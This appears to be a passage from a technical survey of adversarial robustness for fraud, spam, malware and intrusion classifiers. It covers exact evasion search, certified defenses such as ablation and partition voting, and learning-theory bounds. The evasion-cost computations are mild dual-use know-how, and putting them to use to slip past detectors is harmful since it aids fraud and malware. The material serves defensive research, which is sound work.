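The attacker starts with u = 0 and v = 3, where the output is −2, and wants an output of at least 0. The variable p₁ is 1 if u < 1, p₂ is 1 if u < 2, and p₃ is 1 if v < 1. Each is 0 otherwise. The variables l₁ to l₄ stand for the four leaves, in the order above, and the variable for the leaf that the input reaches equals 1.

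| What the constraint ensures | Formula |
|---|---|
| A value below 1 is also below 2 | p₁ ≤ p₂ |
| The input reaches exactly one leaf | l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 |
| The leaf agrees with the comparisons | l₁ + l₂ = p₂, l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂, l₃ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l₄ |
| The attack succeeds | −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 |

The attacker has to change u only to make "u < 1" false, and v only to make "v < 1" true, so the number of changed features is

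(1 − p₁) + p₃

The solver minimizes this and finds that raising u to 1 is enough. With more trees, each tree gets its own leaf constraints, and the last constraint adds up all the trees' outputs.

The program can account for the price of each change. If changing u costs $5 and changing v costs $2, it minimizes 5(1 − p₁) + 2p₃ instead. Chen and colleagues note that any linear cost works, and that if the solver finds the constraints impossible to satisfy, no evasion exists. A researcher can also add integrity constraints, such as requiring that exactly K − 1 of the K columns of a one-hot feature be zero. Exact search can therefore find the minimum evasion cost in dollars, considering only valid records.

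Finding the smallest change that alters the output can take a long time for an ensemble of trees. For a single tree, a program can go through the leaves and find the smallest change that reaches each one, without a solver. An ensemble needs one leaf from every tree, all compatible with the same input, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof uses 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. Each of the N clauses becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and −N if it is false. One false clause makes the total negative, so the total is positive only if every clause is true.

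The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten 2s and 6s. A model with 1,000 boosted trees misclassified only 0.25% of unaltered images, but the tree ensembles were the easiest of the seven models to evade under every norm. The comparison somewhat favors two of the other models, a neural network and an SVM, because the researchers had only approximate attacks for them, which may have missed smaller changes.

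The researchers then trained a boosted model on more than 11 million images, each with up to 28 altered pixels. The new model was slightly more accurate, and attackers had to change more pixels to fool it, but smaller changes than before were enough when measured by the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm. The solver was still running after a day, so the researchers reported the best attack it found within an hour. That attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change needed to fool the model that seemed hardest to evade.

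Later verifiers are faster. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) mentions one from 2019 for boosted trees, along with a method for training models to be provably robust to l-infinity changes. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), verification time still grew exponentially with model size. Checking the test sets took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees.

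Exact search also works for small neural networks. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, improve the bounds that such a search uses to rule out cases. Suppose changing each of three pixels could raise a linear function by at most 5, 2 and 1 respectively. If an attacker may change two pixels, the largest possible increase is 5 + 2 = 7. Multiplying the largest contribution by the number of changes gives a looser bound of 10, which might fail to prove that a safe image is safe. The tighter bound made the best existing verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

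### Hiding most of the features

Random ablation doesn't require searching the model. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) make many copies of an input. Each copy keeps k randomly chosen features out of d and replaces the rest with a marker that means "hidden". A base model classifies every copy, and the most common answer becomes the final prediction.

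An attacker who changes a few features can affect only the copies that show at least one of them. If r features change, the share of such copies is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With d = 100, k = 10 and r = 3, this is

1 − (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.27

In the worst case, all of these copies switch to the attacker's answer. If the original answer won more than about 77% of all the copies, it still keeps more than half, so no change to any three features can alter the result.

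Nobody can classify every possible copy, so Levine and Feizi used 10,000 random ones to estimate a lower bound on the winning share. Each certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence. The table shows results for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

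| Images | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, ablation | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

The results depend heavily on k, the number of pixels kept. On MNIST, raising k to 100 increased clean accuracy to 98.8% but halved the median certificate to 4, while lowering k to 5 reduced accuracy to 32%.

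The best attack Levine and Feizi tried on the MNIST model needed a median of 31 changed pixels, so the true median is probably between 8 and 31. The same attack needed 9 against an ordinary network.

### Giving each model its own features

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the features into separate parts and train one model on each. The models then vote. Their method, feature partition aggregation, has a very simple proof. Each feature belongs to one part, so changing it can flip at most one vote, and each flipped vote narrows the winner's lead by two. If ties don't matter, the number of changes certified is

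half the lead, rounded down

If nine models vote 7 to 2, the lead is 5, so the certificate covers two changes. Two flipped votes would leave the count at 5 to 4, and a third would reverse the decision. The proof is exact, requires only one prediction from each model, and works with any kind of model, including trees. It also holds if an attacker tampers with the same features during training.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared this with a later version of random ablation that has a tighter proof. Two of their datasets are tabular. Weather has 128 features, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature. Ames has 352 features, and a predicted house price must be within 15% of the true price. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, followed by the median certificate.

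| Data | One ordinary model | Random ablation | Partition voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 64.7%, 10 pixels | 62.4%, 13 pixels |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 93.1%, 10 pixels | 87.2%, 12 pixels |
| Weather | 92.6% | 75.2%, 1 feature | 76.1%, 4 features |
| Ames | 88.1% | 67.2%, 1 feature | 65.5%, 3 features |

With fewer models, partition voting matched the ablation method's median certificates and was more accurate, reaching 75.0% on CIFAR-10, for example. Its certified accuracy there with 24 changed pixels was 41.6%, compared with 37.3% for ablation. It was also 235 to 3,134 times as fast.

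The comparison on tabular data isn't quite even, because partition voting used boosted trees while ablation had to use linear models. When Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted partition voting to linear models too, its best medians fell to 3 features on Weather and 2 on Ames, still more than ablation achieved.

Making predictions certifiable lowered accuracy on the Weather data. Eleven models voting together had a clean accuracy of 82.5%, about 10 points below a single model, because no model could combine features from different parts. Their certified accuracy was 78.9% for one changed feature, 58.9% for three and 19.4% for five. Eleven models can certify at most five changes, since six flipped votes always change a unanimous decision.

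### From a number of changes to a price

These certificates count changes, so a $1 change uses up as much of the limit as a $1,000 one. When there are two possible answers and the prices of changing different features add up, the partition vote also gives a certificate in money:

1. For each part, find the price of the cheapest feasible change to any of its features.
2. To flip a model's vote, the attacker must change at least one feature in its part, and so must pay at least that price.
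3. After a vote of 7 to 2, the attacker has to flip three of the seven majority votes. Changing the other two parts doesn't help, because those models already give the attacker's answer.
4. Evasion therefore costs at least the sum of the three lowest prices among the seven majority parts.

If the cheapest changes in those seven parts cost $1, $2, $5, $10, $10, $20 and $40, no attacker with less than $8 can reverse the decision. The cheapest successful attack may cost much more, since the cheapest change in a part may not flip its vote. The bound is valid as long as the defender does not overestimate prices.

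This also suggests that it is better to put features that are cheap to change in the same part. Suppose three features cost $1 each to change. If they are in three different majority parts, the guarantee is only $3. If they are all in the first of the seven parts above, an attacker who changes all three controls only one vote, and the guarantee stays at $8. Hammoudeh and Lowd divided their tables at random, which tends to scatter the cheap features.

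Random ablation can also account for prices. The defender could keep each feature independently with a probability proportional to its price, say 1% per dollar, rather than keeping all features equally often. A $1 feature would appear in 1% of the copies and a $30 feature in 30%. The share of copies that contain any changed feature is at most the sum of the changed features' probabilities, so an attack that costs $35 affects at most 35% of the copies. If the base model gives the right answer on 90% of the copies, every attack that costs less than $40 fails. But cheap features would rarely appear in the copies, so the base model's accuracy would depend on how informative the expensive ones are.

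### Edited text and programs

A fixed list of features is a poor description of an email or a program, where one inserted word or byte shifts everything after it. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. RS-Del certifies this distance by deleting each element at random with probability q and taking a vote over the shortened copies. If an attacker replaces r bytes, a copy is unaffected when all r of them happen to be deleted, which has probability qʳ. With two classes and equal thresholds, the answer is safe if

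winning share − (1 − qʳ) ≥ ½

Huang and colleagues prove that the same formula holds when the attacker can also insert and delete bytes. If each copy loses 99% of its bytes and 95% of the copies agree, the certificate covers 59 edits. With a standard malware detector, their certified accuracy was 91% at 128 edited bytes.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, improves the method for text by deleting a larger share of the words in longer inputs. A long email can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be recognizable as spam. If the goal is to keep about 20 words, the method deletes 80% of a 100-word message and 98% of a 1,000-word one. Across four tasks, including spam detection, this raised the average certified distance by more than 50% over earlier methods and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The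 distance still doesn't reflect how useful a change is to the spammer, because replacing "money" with "cash" counts as one edit, and so does replacing it with nonsense.

### Network traffic

Someone who controls one end of a connection can choose the size and timing of the packets they send but not the replies. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, therefore adds random noise only to the 14 to 27 features that an attacker controls directly. As with ablation, the detector (here a language model that reads the features as text) classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning share is p, the answer is certified within an l2 radius of

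σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the bell curve back into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, the radius is 0.5.

Li's certified accuracy was 55% to 100% on two of three datasets, at a radius large enough to cover changing every controllable feature at once by 5% of its range. This accuracy depended heavily on training the detector on noisy records, and without that training it was only 14% to 57% on the same two datasets. On the third dataset, certified accuracy was at most 24% until Li added more noisy copies to the training data, which raised it to 69% and 76% for the two language models tested.

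Five percent of the range is a sensible limit for packet sizes but not for yes-or-no features. The detector also reads flags in the packet header, which are either 0 or 1, so flipping one is a change of size 1. Li's median certified radii were between about 0.45 and 0.96, and at those radii the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who flips a single flag.

*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies against padding, delays and inserted dummy packets together. Its guarantees were much stronger than those of earlier methods on six traffic models and two datasets.

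### When one action changes many features

Counting changed features works only if the attacker has to change them separately. A fraudster who switches to another stolen card resets every total computed from the old card's history. If those totals belong to three parts that voted with the majority, one purchase can flip three votes, and a certificate for two changed features does not cover that change.

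The defender could put all the features that an action affects into the same part. But a card switch affects so many that one part might contain most of the table, leaving few features for the other models. Alternatively, the defender can count actions instead of features. If no action reaches more than two majority parts, flipping three votes takes at least two actions. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that when models share features, so that one change can flip several votes, computing the best possible guarantee (the exact certificate) is NP-hard in general.

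Noise-based certificates have a similar gap. Li's method adds no noise to features that attackers influence only indirectly, such as the overall flow rate. Sending more packets can change that rate too, which takes the record outside the certified region. Li points out that dependencies among the controllable features don't weaken the guarantee, because they only reduce what an attacker can do.

Exact search handles dependencies between features best when they are linear. It can enforce one-hot columns, but the formula for a loan's monthly payment is nonlinear and would need an approximation or a different solver.

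### Whether the certified budget is large enough

Many certificates are correct but cover fewer changes than a real attacker can make. A guarantee of 128 bytes covers far more edits than could be checked one by one, but a malware author who pastes in code from a harmless program can easily add more than 128 bytes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies a defended version of GPT-4o against any attack that changes about two tokens (words or parts of words) on average, but someone writing a prompt can change all of them. A guarantee of four features, the median on the Weather data, would also be of limited use for the HomeCredit loans, where Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change 28 of 33 features.

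A small certificate can still be enough if the attacker gains little from evasion. A guarantee that evasion costs at least $8 would deter a spammer who earns $2 from a message, but not a fraudster who would gain $267 from a payment. A bank could therefore compare the certified cost of evasion for each payment with the payment's amount, and report the share of payments, and of money, for which fraud can't be profitable.

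## How the budget affects what can be learned

In some theorems, the number of training examples needed to learn a robust model grows exponentially with the attacker's budget. In others it grows slowly, and in a few it doesn't depend on the budget. Much of the difference comes from how researchers define a successful attack.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

Write h(x) for the model's output on an input x, and c(x) for the right answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with h(x'), the output on the altered input:

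- Prediction change: h(x') differs from h(x), the model's earlier output.
- Corrupted instance: h(x') differs from c(x), the right answer for the original input.
- Error region: h(x') differs from c(x'), the right answer for the altered input.

Suppose borrowers repay if they have a job and savings, but a model approves anyone with a job and a phone contract. The model would wrongly approve an applicant who has a job and a phone contract but no savings. The last three columns show whether each definition counts the change as a success.

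| Applicant's change | Model's output | Right answer now | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | approve | refuse | no | yes | yes |
| Gains savings | approve | approve | no | yes | no |
| Ends phone contract | refuse | refuse | yes | no | no |
| Does both | refuse | approve | yes | no | yes |

The definitions agree if the model was right about the original input and the right answer stays the same after the change. Image researchers usually assume both. Fraud researchers compare the output with the original answer, but if applicants can actually become able to repay, the error-region definition is the better test.

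The choice can greatly affect how robust a model seems. Diochnos and colleagues trained a simple learner on 7,232 random inputs with 100 yes-or-no features. The true rule was a monotone conjunction, which is positive when every feature on a list is on. The learner starts with all 100 features on its list and removes any feature that is off in a positive example. If the true list has 20 features, only about one random input in a million is positive, so the training set almost never contains one and the learner keeps all 100 features.

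This model is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 unaltered inputs. Changing its output takes about 50 flips on average, because about half of the 100 features are off. But switching on only the missing features among the 20 that matter, about 10 flips, makes the right answer positive while the model's output stays negative. A successful attack therefore needs about 50 flips on average under the first two definitions and about 10 under the third.

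### How far an input is from an error

Even a very accurate model can have an error close to most inputs. Suppose an input is a string of 10,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The number of ones averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2 = 50. Suppose the model is wrong only on the 1% of inputs with the fewest ones, which lie at least 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Half of all inputs have 5,000 ones or fewer, and each of these can reach the error region by changing at most about 117 ones to zeros.

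Placing the errors elsewhere would not protect the model. The isoperimetric theorem for bit strings, which Harper proved in 1966, identifies the regions that are hardest to reach. For a given size, they are balls, meaning all strings within some number of flips of a center. The inputs with the fewest ones form a ball around the all-zero string, so at least as many inputs lie within 117 flips of any other 1% region. For large n, the number of flips that brings a share μ' of inputs into an error region of size μ is at most about

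½ · √n · [Φ⁻¹(μ') − Φ⁻¹(μ)]

For μ = 1% and μ' = 50%, this is a little under 1.17√n. Making the model more accurate helps surprisingly little. If it erred on only one input in a million, about 238 flips would still be enough to make it err on half of all inputs.

The result uses the error-region definition, so it does not apply to a model that is never wrong, whereas the transport bound applies to every classifier. The result also proves only that an error is nearby, not that an attacker could find it.

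The result may not apply to real features either. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover distributions such as those of images, and it counts flips as if every feature were equally easy to change. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 features cost $1 each to flip and the rest cost $100. If the model errs on the 1% of inputs with the fewest ones among the cheap features, about 12 flips per input are enough to cause errors on half of all inputs, at a cost of up to $12 each. If the errors instead depend in the same way on the expensive features, an input with an average number of ones needs about 116 flips, which cost $11,600. Both models have the same error rate, and the number of flips alone doesn't show how much cheaper the first is to attack.

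### The logarithmic limit

Learning theorists usually work with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner receives random labeled examples and must, with high probability, produce a rule with a small error. Learning is efficient if the number of examples grows at most polynomially with the number of features n. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) adds an attacker who can flip up to ρ features and uses the error-region definition.

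Without any assumption about the data, a budget of even one flip makes efficient learning impossible for all but trivial sets of rules. For example, suppose the right answer depends either on feature 1 alone or on feature 2 alone, and the two features always match in the data. The learner can't tell which feature matters from any number of examples, and flipping one of them makes the two candidate rules disagree. Whatever rule the learner chooses, its error under attack is at least one half for one of the two candidates.

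Gourdeau and colleagues assume that if two inputs differ in one feature, their probabilities are within a fixed factor of each other. This assumption holds for uniformly random bits but fails for most tables, because integrity constraints give many combinations of values a probability of zero.

With this assumption, monotone conjunctions are efficiently learnable if the attacker can flip on the order of log n features. Beyond that, learning takes too many examples even on uniformly random bits. The proof that it fails uses two candidate rules with 2ρ features each and none in common:

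1. A random input is positive under either rule with probability 1 in 2^(2ρ). With ρ = 10, this is about one in a million, so a training set of 100,000 examples will probably contain only negative ones and fit both rules.
2. About half of all inputs have at least half of the second rule's features switched on. An attacker can switch on the rest with at most ρ flips, which makes the input positive under the second rule but almost never under the first.
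3. A model can give only one answer to that altered input, so it is wrong under one of the rules. For at least one rule, its error under attack is about a quarter or more.

The proof's formula also gives the largest training set that still has at least an even chance of containing no positive example of either rule:

| Flips (ρ) | Features in each rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 355 |
| 10 | 20 | 363,000 |
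| 15 | 30 | 372 million |
| 20 | 40 | 381 billion |

Each extra flip allowed by the budget ρ multiplies 2^(2ρ) by four. The limit on the budget is logarithmic because 2^(2ρ) equals n² when ρ is log₂ n, and n² is still polynomial. If ρ grows faster than every multiple of log n, 2^(2ρ) eventually exceeds every polynomial in n.

The proof that learning succeeds below the limit uses the same simple learner that kept all 100 features. If the true list is short, positive examples are common enough for the learner to recover it exactly, which leaves no errors for the attacker to exploit. If the list is long, the learner may get it wrong, but the attacker can almost never switch on enough features to make the right answer positive. With 60 features on the list and 10 flips, the attacker succeeds on fewer than one random input in ten million.

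*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves that the number of examples must grow at least exponentially with the number of flips, ρ. An earlier lower bound grew exponentially with ρ²/n, where n is the number of features, so it was informative only for attackers with about √n flips or more. The new bound holds for monotone conjunctions and every family of rules that contains them. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) lists linear classifiers among these families, so the bound covers the type of model that many spam filters use.

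The positive result also extends to decision lists, which apply a series of if-then tests in order and stop at the first that fits. It is an open question whether all efficient learners automatically withstand log n flips on uniformly random inputs. Results for the families of rules that researchers had studied by 2022 all suggested that they do.

The limit applies to learners that only receive random examples. A learner that can choose inputs and get their correct labels can find a monotone conjunction exactly. It starts with an input that has every feature on, which is always labeled positive, and switches off one feature at a time to see whether the label changes. With 10,000 features, this takes 10,000 queries, whatever the attacker's budget. A bank or the operator of a spam filter may therefore gain more from having experts label constructed cases than from collecting more ordinary ones,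 provided the experts can judge such cases.

Robust learning can also require much more computation. In the 2019 paper, Gourdeau and colleagues take a problem that is hard to learn, repeat each feature 2k + 1 times, and add the right answer as an extra feature. An ordinary learner can copy that feature and be right every time. An attacker who can flip k features can change the extra feature but not the majority in any group of copies, so a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem.

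### Any set of reachable inputs

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) covers changes other than flips. It lets each input x have any set of altered versions, which could be every feasible input within a dollar budget. It uses the corrupted-instance definition and makes no assumption about the data distribution.

The result depends on the VC dimension of the learner's family of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds on a single score, it is 1, because no threshold can accept the lower of two scores and reject the higher. For linear classifiers with n features, it is n + 1. In ordinary learning, a family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the learner can choose the rule with the fewest errors on the training data.

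Montasser and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is also enough to learn against any such attacker, but the learner may have to output a rule from outside the family. In their example, every input should be accepted. Each rule accepts all the original inputs but wrongly rejects one altered version of some of them, and no two rules reject the same altered version. The learner can tell from the training examples which rules are weak near those examples but not which are weak elsewhere, so if it has to choose a single rule, it can fail however much data it has. A majority vote of any three rules, which may not itself belong to the family, is always right because at most one of the three is wrong on any input.

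The general method also uses a vote. It trains many rules on small subsets of the data and combines them so that a majority is right on every altered version of every training example. The number of training examples it needs grows with the VC dimension times the dual VC dimension, which is the same measure with the roles of rules and inputs swapped. The two are similar in size for linear classifiers, but the dual can be exponentially larger for other families.

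If each input has at most k altered versions, another bound grows only with log k. With 1,000 yes-or-no features and up to three flips, k is about 167 million, but log₂ k is about 27.

This is compatible with the exponential bound, which also covers linear classifiers, because the two results define failure differently. Suppose the true rule has 20 features, the attacker can flip 10, and the model rejects every input. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the model fails only on the one input in a million that was already positive. Under the error-region definition, it fails on about half of all inputs, because the attacker can turn them into inputs whose correct label is positive. A phisher gains nothing by building an honest website that the detector blocks, so the exponential bound has little relevance to phishing. It is more relevant to lending, where an applicant who becomes creditworthy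 could still be refused.

A larger budget can make learning easier under the corrupted-instance definition. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, the only useful rules are accepting everything and rejecting everything. If one of them makes no errors, a single labeled example is enough to identify it. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018) defines an adversarial VC dimension, which takes the attacker's changes into account, and proves that it can be larger or smaller than the ordinary VC dimension. For linear classifiers and norm-bounded attackers, the two dimensions are equal.

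*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) extends this to people who may want different answers. For linear classifiers, the strategic VC dimension is never higher than the ordinary VC dimension. In the simplest case, where everyone wants to be accepted and can raise their score by at most s, a classifier with threshold T accepts exactly the people whose original scores were at least T − s. This is also a linear classifier, so a larger budget moves the threshold but adds no new patterns to learn.

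*Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* proves that strategic behavior can greatly raise the VC dimension of the losses a learner has to estimate. It also proves that this dimension isn't a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn, so a higher VC dimension doesn't always mean that learning takes more data.

### Counting the arrows in a manipulation graph

A manipulation graph represents the size of the budget by the out-degree, the number of arrows leaving a point. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* proves that if every point has at most k arrows leaving it, any learnable family of rules stays learnable. The number of examples needed grows roughly with d · log k, where d is the family's VC dimension, and no method can do much better in general.

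The logarithm comes from a counting argument. Each of m people has a starting point and k points they could move to, and the decisions they receive depend only on how the classifier labels these m(k + 1) points. A family of classifiers with VC dimension d can label the points in at most about (m(k + 1))^d ways. Producing every pattern of decisions for the m people requires at least 2^m labelings, so m can't be much larger than d · log k.

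The institution also needs to know people's original features. While gathering training data, it can get them by temporarily accepting or refusing everyone, so that nobody has a reason to change their features. An institution that must decide well from the first applicant can't do this. If it sees each person's original features before choosing a rule, as a lender might when a customer asks for a quote, strategic behavior multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about log k. If it sees them only after choosing the rule, the factor is about k.

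The factor k grows much faster with the budget than log k does. If each of the 28 changeable features in the HomeCredit loan data had only two values, an applicant who could change one feature would have 28 options, and one who could change up to three would have 3,682. Raising the budget from one to three would therefore multiply k by more than 130 and log k by about 2.5.

Ahmadi and colleagues show why the halving algorithm, the usual method of learning from mistakes, fails. The algorithm follows the majority of the remaining rules and discards those that were wrong. In the earlier example of 1,024 positions around a center, all but one of the rules reject any given position, so the majority rejects everyone, including a qualified person at the center. But each rule on its own would have accepted that person after a move, so the algorithm has no rule to discard and can repeat the mistake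 forever. They prove that a modified version makes at most on the order of k · ln(number of rules) mistakes, and that in some cases every deterministic method must make at least k − 1.

The bounds also cover graphs in which changing a feature has a cost. An arrow is added between any two points if the lowest-cost route between them costs no more than approval is worth. Lower costs therefore mean more arrows and a higher bound on mistakes.

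Choosing a rule at random can help, depending on when the institution draws and reveals it. If people respond to the announced probabilities before the rule is drawn, the number of mistakes can still grow with the out-degree. If the institution draws and reveals the rule before people respond, its mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule grow more slowly than the number of people. In the example, a qualified person at the center can then move to whichever position the drawn rule accepts. For an unqualified person already at one of the positions, the chance that the rule accepts that position is only 1 in 1,024.

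### When everyone wants the same answer

A shared goal makes behavior easier to predict than an adversary's. If everyone wants approval, the outcome for a person with features x is

approved if some x' within reach of x has h(x') = approve, and refused otherwise

The outcome doesn't depend on whether the person is qualified, so the institution can treat the whole expression as a single classifier of the original features and fit it with ordinary methods. Against an adversary, the model has to approve every altered version of a qualified applicant and refuse every altered version of an unqualified one. No model can do both if a qualified and an unqualified applicant can be altered to have the same features. If both applicants instead want approval, a stricter rule may still separate them, as the higher loan threshold did.

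But a shared goal doesn't guarantee that an institution can find the right rule. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, construct a family of rules on a single number that is very easy to learn until people can move a short distance. In a small version, one person starts at 4/3, another starts at 7/3, and each can move by up to 1/3:

| Numbers the rule accepts | Person at 4/3 | Person at 7/3 |
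|---|---|---|
| None | refused | refused |
| 1.1 | approved | refused |
| 2.01 | refused | approved |
| 1.11 and 2.11 | approved | approved |

Filmus and colleagues build a single family of rules whose VC dimension is 1 when people can't move and infinite when they can, however short the distance. In the example with two people, no two rules accept the same number, so the VC dimension is 1 before anyone moves. After people move, the rules produce every pattern of decisions for the two people. The same construction works for any number of people if the numbers have more decimal places. Decisions about past applicants then give no information about new ones, so no amount of data is enough.

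An adversary with the same range of movement doesn't create this problem, because Montasser and colleagues proved that any family of rules with a finite VC dimension can be learned against an adversary. But this guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as the best rule in the family, and here every rule that approves only isolated numbers does badly when an adversary can move people off those numbers. When applicants want approval, a perfect rule may exist but be impossible to find. A shared goal can therefore lower the best achievable error without making the best rule easier to learn.

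The difficulty disappears for most rules that people would use. Filmus and colleagues prove that learning stays possible if fixed formulas can describe both the rules and the reachable changes with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. For an error of at most ε, the main part of the number of examples grows with

k · log(1/ε) / ε

where k is now the number of adjustable parameters in the rule, such as the weights of a linear classifier. The full bound includes a constant that the general theorem doesn't specify, but they give explicit bounds for large classes of formulas.

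Weighted sums of prices, separate prices for increases and decreases, and the loan-payment formula that made exact certificates difficult all meet this condition. The budget can also depend on the person, for example when applicants with more money can change more. In many of these cases the budget enters the formula as a single number, so doubling it leaves the explicit bounds unchanged. The theorem does not cover rules or changes that oscillate without limit.

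The theorem also assumes that changing an input doesn't change the right answer. Filmus and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Attias and colleagues in which a family with a finite VC dimension is no longer learnable when people really improve.
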